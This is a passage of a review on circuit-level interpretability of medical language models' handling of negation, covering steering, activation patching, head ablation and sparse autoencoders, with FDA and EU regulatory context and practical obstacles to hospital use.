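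Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all eleven models use these directions, but their table supports this for only eight. In two 27B Gemma models, the effect could be zero, and in MedGemma 4B, random directions worked slightly better than the right ones. From the seventh group onwards, the prompt also lists the wrong diagnosis codes beside the names, so "sense organs" has the codes for circulatory disease. This may have interfered with models that had learned the codes.

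They found that the disease group was about equally easy to read at almost every layer, but steering in the Qwen models worked best between roughly 60% and 85% of the way through. In Qwen3 8B, steering at the effective depth changed the answer's probability by up to 0.283, compared with 0.022 at other layers where the group was just as readable. A classifier that detects negation at layer 4 therefore doesn't show that layer 4 is the place to intervene.

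In a more realistic test, the team steered three models at every token as they generated free-text diagnoses. This produced one or two more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, and steering towards the wrong group made the diagnoses worse.

The paper calls the concept centres circuits, but they are directions. The team didn't trace which heads and MLP blocks write to them or read from them. They also didn't test negation. Their specificity checks used full summaries, bare diagnoses, group titles, summaries from neighbouring groups and non-medical sentences, but no summaries with negated findings. "No evidence of heart failure" could activate the circulatory direction as strongly as "heart failure" does. A hospital that monitored the direction would then get false alarms for healthy patients.

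### From layers to attention heads

Activation patching can show where a model processes medical information. In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) applied it and three other methods to five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and MedGemma 27B. They patched the attention heads and MLP blocks one layer at a time, using pairs of answers such as "Angina" and "Pneumonia". They also removed whole layers, measured how sensitive the output was to each layer's weights, and looked for clusters in the activations.

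The resulting map is coarse. In Llama 3.3 70B, it places symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, and drugs in layers 15 to 45. For three of the four methods, the map shows whichever layers score in the top quarter, so it would mark some layers as important even if all of them mattered about equally. It can guide finer patching but doesn't identify a circuit. Marinescu and colleagues mention an earlier study by He and colleagues that reported circuits in MedLlama 8B. Some of those circuits detected a patient's symptoms whether the model was diagnosing, recommending treatment or summarising.

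The study closest to circuit analysis is *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why a misleading sentence can override what an X-ray shows in models that read both images and text. In one example, the X-ray clearly shows pneumonia, the text adds "no cough reported", and the model answers that there is no pneumonia. The study used Hulu-Med 4B and InternVL3.5 4B with two sets of questions about medical images.

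First, they measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong answer to the right one, both without the misleading text ($a$) and with it ($b$). They then patched each layer's output from the run without the misleading text into the run with it, and scored the layer by how much of the damage this repaired:

$$S(l) = |b - a| - |p_l - a|$$

Here $p_l$ is the preference after patching layer $l$.

Suppose the preference is −2 without the misleading text and +1 with it, and patching a layer lowers it to −1. The text caused a change of 3, of which 1 remains after patching, so the layer scores 2. The scores peaked in layers 12 to 17 in Hulu-Med and in layers 14 to 20 in InternVL.

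Next, they suppressed individual heads in the important layers. They selected the heads whose removal weakened the misleading text's influence without making the model worse on ordinary questions. Fewer than 1% of all heads met both conditions. Suppressing these heads reduced the share of cases in which the model followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. A different set of heads made the models commit to a diagnosis when part of the image was hidden, and suppressing those made the models more likely to answer that they didn't know.

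These are causal effects of specific components in medical models, but Zhu and colleagues found only a set of heads to switch off, not a full circuit. Their method selects heads that aren't needed for ordinary questions, so it leaves out any head that helps with both negation and ordinary questions. They also assume that other heads don't compensate when one is removed. That assumption failed for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over.

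The experiment doesn't test negation specifically, even though its example contains a negation, because the heads might respond to any text that conflicts with the image. Comparing "no cough reported" with "cough reported" on the same X-ray would show whether they respond to the word "no". This comparison would also be a fairer test, because a patient can have pneumonia without a cough, so "no cough reported" is not really evidence against what the image shows.

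### The missing study

A search found no circuit study of negation in clinical text. Al Mofael and colleagues reported negation heads in GPT-2 small, but they studied everyday sentences, and their evidence was weak even for those. The closest clinical experiment is in Vu and Sheshappanavar's X-ray retrieval study.

Vu and Sheshappanavar set each of the text encoder's 96 attention heads to zero in turn and measured how far this changed the similarity between the prompt "No evidence of pleural effusion." and a chest X-ray. In the untuned model, a few scattered heads produced most of the change. After the second round of training, the heads that raised the similarity were concentrated in the middle and late layers. They interpret this as deeper and more consistent processing of negation. They also cite Quantmeyer and colleagues (2024), who traced negation in CLIP with everyday images and found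 it mainly in the middle layers of the text encoder.

The ablation experiment can't support that interpretation, because it used one prompt and one image for each model and had no affirmative prompt for comparison. A head that responds to "pleural effusion" would look just as important as one that responds to "No". Zeroing the heads one at a time could also have missed heads that duplicate each other's function.

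Researchers could run a better experiment with existing models and data. MedGemma 4B is open, and Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, found that SAEs trained for Gemma 3 reconstruct MedGemma's activations almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.997. Researchers could build prompt pairs from the i2b2 test set, which contains 2,594 absent findings in sentences that clinicians wrote. They would need several wordings of each question, because MedGemma changed its answer 14.6% of the time when Sadanandan and Behzadan rephrased 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A study with only one wording could mistake that instability for an effect of "no".

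## Why hospitals and device makers do not yet use circuit analysis routinely

A search found no hospital or device maker that reports using circuit analysis to choose, test or monitor a clinical tool. Some companies may do this privately, but the published evidence suggests that hospitals and device makers use other methods.

Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed papers published from 2019 to July 2026. The widely used methods they name include attention visualisation and two methods, SHAP and LIME, that estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Circuit analysis is not among the examples in their abstract. Only one person screened the papers, so the omission is weak evidence. But the commercial products they describe offer even simpler explanations. One fracture detector draws a box around the suspected injury, which a radiologist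 can check against the X-ray.

Public summaries of medical devices probably wouldn't reveal circuit analysis even if companies had done it. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that companies publish the class of model, the data behind it, its statistical confidence and any plans for updates. The list doesn't include internal mechanisms, and companies can leave out trade secrets.

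Timing is also part of the explanation. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. That month the agency cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The software detects and locates abnormalities, according to Hall (2026) in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*. Software that drafts radiology reports has not yet reached the market. In late November one such product received a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, according to the company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

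Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy (2026), in *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems*, list several obstacles to using circuits in practice. The methods need a lot of computation and access to proprietary models, transfer poorly between architectures, lack standard evaluations, and are hard to explain to clinicians and regulators. They propose a competing method, and their point about evaluation has been weaker since the MIB benchmark appeared in 2025. The other obstacles are real, though computation is probably the least serious, since a gradient-based search takes minutes on a small model.

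### Access to the weights

Activation patching requires the model's weights and activations. This obstacle is institutional, because the organisation responsible for the patient often doesn't have the weights.

| Organisation | What it usually has | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital using a finished product | Inputs and outputs | Whether the answer changes when "no" becomes "clear" |
| Device maker using another company's closed model | Inputs, outputs and sometimes token probabilities | The same, plus the size of the change |
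| Hospital or device maker running an open model | Weights and activations | Everything, including circuits |
| Developer of a closed model | Weights and activations | Everything, but perhaps without clinical notes or knowledge of how customers use the model |

Token probabilities are more useful than they might seem. The logit difference between two answers equals the difference between their log-probabilities:

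$$\log P(\text{absent}) - \log P(\text{present}) = \ell(\text{absent}) - \ell(\text{present})$$

A device maker with these probabilities can therefore calculate the model's bias towards one answer and the effect of the negation cue, as defined earlier, without seeing inside the model. From these two values, the maker can tell whether the model ignores "no" or responds to it too weakly, but not which components are responsible.

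Device makers can know little about the third-party models they build on. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that such a model may determine when a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output, although the device maker has limited access to proprietary information about the model.

The FDA has suggested a partial remedy, a voluntary "master file" that a model's developer would submit to the agency in confidence. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* says the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates. The file would not let a device maker patch an attention head. The device maker would still have to demonstrate safety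 and effectiveness itself (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The negation studies suggest that a device maker can't study an open model and assume that a closed one works the same way. Removing the negation signal at the same layer had very different effects in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1.

Open medical models such as MedGemma and models that a hospital trains itself avoid the access problem. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. These centres have patient notes, clinicians and often the model weights, so they seem the most likely place for a first clinical circuit study.

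### Other hospitals, other wording

Two hospitals that run the same model have the same weights and the same possible circuits, but their text differs. One hospital's radiologists may write "No evidence of pneumonia" and another's "Lungs clear", and the model may not use the heads that carry information from "no" when it processes the second phrase.

One technical obstacle is that a circuit can fail when sentences merely switch from active to passive. Negation in another language, such as Chinese, may need entirely different components.

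For ordinary performance tests, the FDA recommends in draft guidance that test data come from sites that did not supply the development data, and suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites. A circuit study could follow this rule by holding out whole hospitals, as well as diseases and cues, but it would need many prompt pairs. Three hospitals, five cues and two note types make 30 combinations, so 200 pairs for each would mean writing and checking 6,000 pairs.

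### Updates

A circuit describes one set of weights. After a model is updated, researchers have to test the circuit again, and if the new model has a different architecture, the old attention head numbers no longer identify the same components.

A device maker may not know that a supplier has changed the model. The FDA has asked for comments on how companies should detect such changes, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms. It is also unclear who should check performance over time. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening".

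Under an existing FDA procedure, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). For generative AI, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options under discussion that range from keeping internal records of a change to getting FDA authorisation first. A company could include a circuit test in its plan, but it would first need to decide what result counts as a failure, and nobody has established such a threshold for negation.

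### Long answers

Nearly all the circuit methods described so far score a choice between two short answers. A program that drafts a radiology report produces hundreds of tokens and can express the same finding in many ways, such as by writing "no pneumonia" or "the lungs are clear", or by not mentioning pneumonia. If the mistake is an omission, there is no wrong token to compare with the right one.

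Generated text also becomes input to the model. For example, a model may write "the report excludes pneumonia" and then use that sentence to recommend a treatment. The negation from the original note is now in the model's own words, and the second step may depend on different heads from the first. An attribution graph explains the prediction of one token, so tracing a 400-token draft completely would take about 400 graphs.

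A researcher can reduce the problem by adding an unfinished sentence, such as "Pneumonia is", to the end of the draft and scoring the next word. This tests whether the model can recover the finding from the text, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote the draft as it did.

### Expert labour

Someone has to decide what each component does, and when the components are sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, medical teams need physicians to label them. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". The researchers recommend recording such disagreements instead of taking a majority vote, and asking senior physicians to settle only the cases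 that stay ambiguous.

By one estimate, training one sparse autoencoder (SAE) costs $1,000 to $4,000, but the same source's figures of 500 to 3,000 GPU-hours at $2 to $4 an hour give up to $12,000. Even $12,000 is a small amount for a company developing a medical device, so physicians' time may be the scarcer resource.

AI can already do part of this work. In the studies described earlier, language models checked prompt pairs for grammar and scope, judged whether promoted words fitted a negated phrase, and wrote rules for when single weights matter. Coding agents can probably write and run most of the patching experiments. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saves in a clinical circuit study. Physicians would still have to decide what ambiguous notes mean, because an agent that misreads "cannot exclude pneumonia" the same way the model does could approve a faulty test.

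### No trials of benefit

No trial seems to have tested whether a circuit finding improves a clinical decision. Metzger and colleagues describe SAE features as tools for auditing a model after training, but stress that the features cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

Hospitals have more direct evidence for other uses of AI. Barbosa and colleagues cite a Chinese hospital where language models improved the accuracy of Alzheimer's diagnosis by 6% and shortened assessments by 37 minutes on average. In another study, AI cut the time to write a report from 573 to 435 seconds. These results don't isolate the effect of an explanation, but unlike a faithfulness score of 0.9, they are in units that a hospital manager can use.

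Researchers could run a useful first trial without patients by giving two groups of engineers the same model with known negation errors and the same number of hours to fix it. One group would receive a circuit analysis and the other only test results. The researchers would then compare how many errors remained on notes from a new hospital and how many new ones each group had introduced. If the circuit group did better, a clinical trial could test whether doctors also made fewer wrong decisions with the repaired tool.

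### What the FDA asks for

The rules depend on what a program reads. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or a radiologist's report.
3. It supports the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
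4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently.

Software that analyses an X-ray fails the FDA's first criterion, but software that reads the sentence "There is no evidence of pneumonia" in a finished report can meet it. In one of its examples, the FDA describes a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis for a professional to review. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for such a program if it otherwise meets the criteria. A tool that misreads negation could therefore reach doctors without any FDA review.

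The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring an explanation. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the general approach, the data and the validation results, even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected inputs. The agency adds that professionals benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient", for example by seeing the patient's data matched to criteria in a practice guideline. A tool could do something similar for negation by showing the original sentence beside the label "absent", which a doctor can check in a moment, unlike a list of attention heads.

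In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks for much more technical detail about AI that does count as a device. A company should describe the model's architecture, inputs, features, parameters and training well enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. The draft does not require the company to explain what the trained model does internally. Two models trained from the same description could process "no" with different attention heads.

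The rest of the draft focuses on performance and use. Companies should set their study plans in advance, keep test data separate, report results for subgroups, and plan how to monitor the device after sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made finishing the draft a priority for fiscal 2027, along with drafting separate guidance on generative AI.

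*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the FDA (2026) announced on August 18, sets out the agency's current thinking on generative AI. The agency emphasises on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA proposes to evaluate devices somewhat as medicine evaluates clinicians. A company would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings. According to Innolitics, the options for the second step range from tests on old records to studies that follow new patients, and include intermediate stages such as running the device silently alongside normal care.

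The FDA would evaluate the final device as a user sees it, "not the foundation model standing alone or other isolated subcomponent", according to the FDA paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A circuit is an isolated subcomponent, so it could at most support the evidence about the whole device. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper has drawn more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so the policy may still change.

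### What the EU asks for

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark before sale. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evaluation and surveillance after sale, and the AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it, so Barbosa and colleagues' statement that the AI Act covers every medical device is too broad.

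The AI Act doesn't require circuit analysis or any other particular method of explanation, though a company could include circuit evidence in its documentation. As Barbosa and colleagues summarise it, the Act requires a high-risk system to come with enough information for its users to interpret the output, understand the system's limits and oversee it effectively. Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy write that the Act is making explainability a legal requirement, which is true only in this general sense.

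According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date appears to apply to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The FDA and the EU both ask companies for evidence of performance, information that users can understand, and monitoring, so neither gives them a strong reason to pay for circuit analysis.

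### Is good performance enough?

Many people in medicine would think it right to put more weight on a tool's test results than on its internal mechanism. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. By the same reasoning, a tool that interprets negation correctly in thousands of notes from several hospitals deserves some trust, regardless of how its attention heads work.

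Explanations can also do harm. In its 2025 draft, the FDA warns that poorly designed explanation tools could "significantly mislead users", and it asks companies to test them like any other part of the device. Barbosa and colleagues add that explanations may not match what the model does and can overload the reader. A convincing explanation could strengthen automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. All of these objections apply to circuits. Several different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, so a doctor who sees one neat diagram may trust it more than the evidence justifies.

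One reason to examine a model's internals is that testing can miss rare errors. If a hospital tests a tool on 3,000 randomly chosen negated sentences and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate on such sentences is below about 0.1%. But a phrase that occurs once in every 10,000 negated sentences has only a 26% chance of appearing in the test. If the hospital processes a million negated sentences a year, that phrase will appear about 100 times.

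Generative AI makes the problem worse because, as the FDA concedes in its discussion paper, the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual kind of testing. Knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour could help testers choose which inputs to check. Researchers have done this on a small scale, using the circuits for closing brackets and identifying indirect objects to predict mistakes that the full models then made.

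Both examples concern simple behaviours in small models. The argument for internal evidence is reasonable, but its supporters have not yet shown that circuits find dangerous clinical errors faster than a good tester does. The argument from performance holds only for the kinds of text that the test contains.

People who disagree about the value of circuit analysis often have different users in mind. A doctor with a patient waiting needs to know whether the tool has read the note correctly, and the best evidence is the note itself. The case for circuit analysis is much stronger for an engineer who has to find out why the tool fails on one hospital's notes, because the engineer has more time and a better reason to examine the model's components.

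### Designing tests

An engineer could use a negation circuit to predict which sentences a model is likely to misread. If the heads that carry "no" to a finding attend to "no" less as the distance between them grows, the engineer could write long lists of negated symptoms and check whether the model still treats the last one as negated. If one head handles "no" and another handles "denies", the engineer could test sentences that contain both.

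Testing a model on known types of mistakes takes less work than circuit analysis and requires no access to the weights. For more than two decades, developers of rule-based systems have collected difficult cases, including long lists, "no change", "rule out" and double negatives. A language model can turn each of these into hundreds of test sentences, and clinicians can review a sample.

For now, the alternative is the better place to start. A circuit would be worth the extra effort if it predicted a failure that was not on the list and the full model then made that mistake on real notes.

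### Checking updates

After an update, an engineer could test whether the old circuit still reproduces the model's response to "no". If it does so less faithfully than before, the engineer might detect a change in the model before it caused many wrong answers.

An engineer would have to test the circuits found before and after a model update on both versions of the model, which is possible only if the versions share an architecture. Comparing only the two lists of edges would be a mistake, because repeated searches of an unchanged model can return very different edges. The comparison could therefore show a large change even if the update had no effect on negation.

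It takes less work to keep a fixed set of paired sentences and run it on every new version of the model. If the model provides token probabilities, the engineer can record the logit difference for each pair as well as the answer. A fall from 4.0 to 0.5 would be a warning even if the model still answered "absent". This gives much of the early warning expected from a circuit, and it works for closed models. The FDA's discussion paper already lists repeated benchmarking and clinician review of sampled outputs among its monitoring options.

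### Warning about errors in use

A hospital could monitor the negation heads while the tool runs and flag a note when they behave unusually. For example, if the heads at "pneumonia" gave almost no attention to a nearby "no", the program could send the finding to a person to check.

The obvious rival is a second program that reads the same note. Suppose a tool processes 10,000 negated findings a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A separate classifier that is right 97% of the time, roughly the level that fine-tuned BioBERT reached on the i2b2 test set, would disagree with the tool in two kinds of case:

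- It would correctly disagree with 97 of the tool's 100 errors.
- It would wrongly disagree with 297 of the 9,900 correct readings.

That makes 394 warnings a month, of which about one in four would be real. The classifier would probably catch fewer than 97 errors, because the calculation assumes that the two programs make mistakes independently, and an awkward sentence can confuse both.

A circuit monitor would have to do at least as well as this, and nobody has published one for clinical negation. Such a monitor is most likely to help with errors that both programs make, because it uses different evidence. But if the tool fails because late attention pushes the output toward the wrong answer, the negation heads may look normal, and a monitor that checks only those heads will miss the error.

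### Repairing the model

The most encouraging clinical result from component-level work is in repairing models. In the *CRAFT* study, suppressing a small set of attention heads made two medical models follow misleading text less often. A similar intervention on the heads that oppose negation might correct errors without retraining the model. However, disabling late attention in general-purpose models still left about a third of negated prompts wrong, which is too many for clinical use.

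Developers can correct negation errors with simpler methods than circuit analysis. They can fine-tune the model on negated clinical sentences, or have a specialised classifier decide whether each finding is present and pass the result to the language model. The training method that strengthened Gemma 3's response to "not" did not require a list of attention heads. A device maker that uses a closed model may only be able to use the classifier.

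Any repair changes the product, which must then pass the same tests again, on ordinary sentences as well as negated ones. Editing a few attention heads may be easier to describe in a change control plan than a full round of training, but it still requires the full set of tests because a head that counteracts the effect of "no" in one sentence may be necessary in another.
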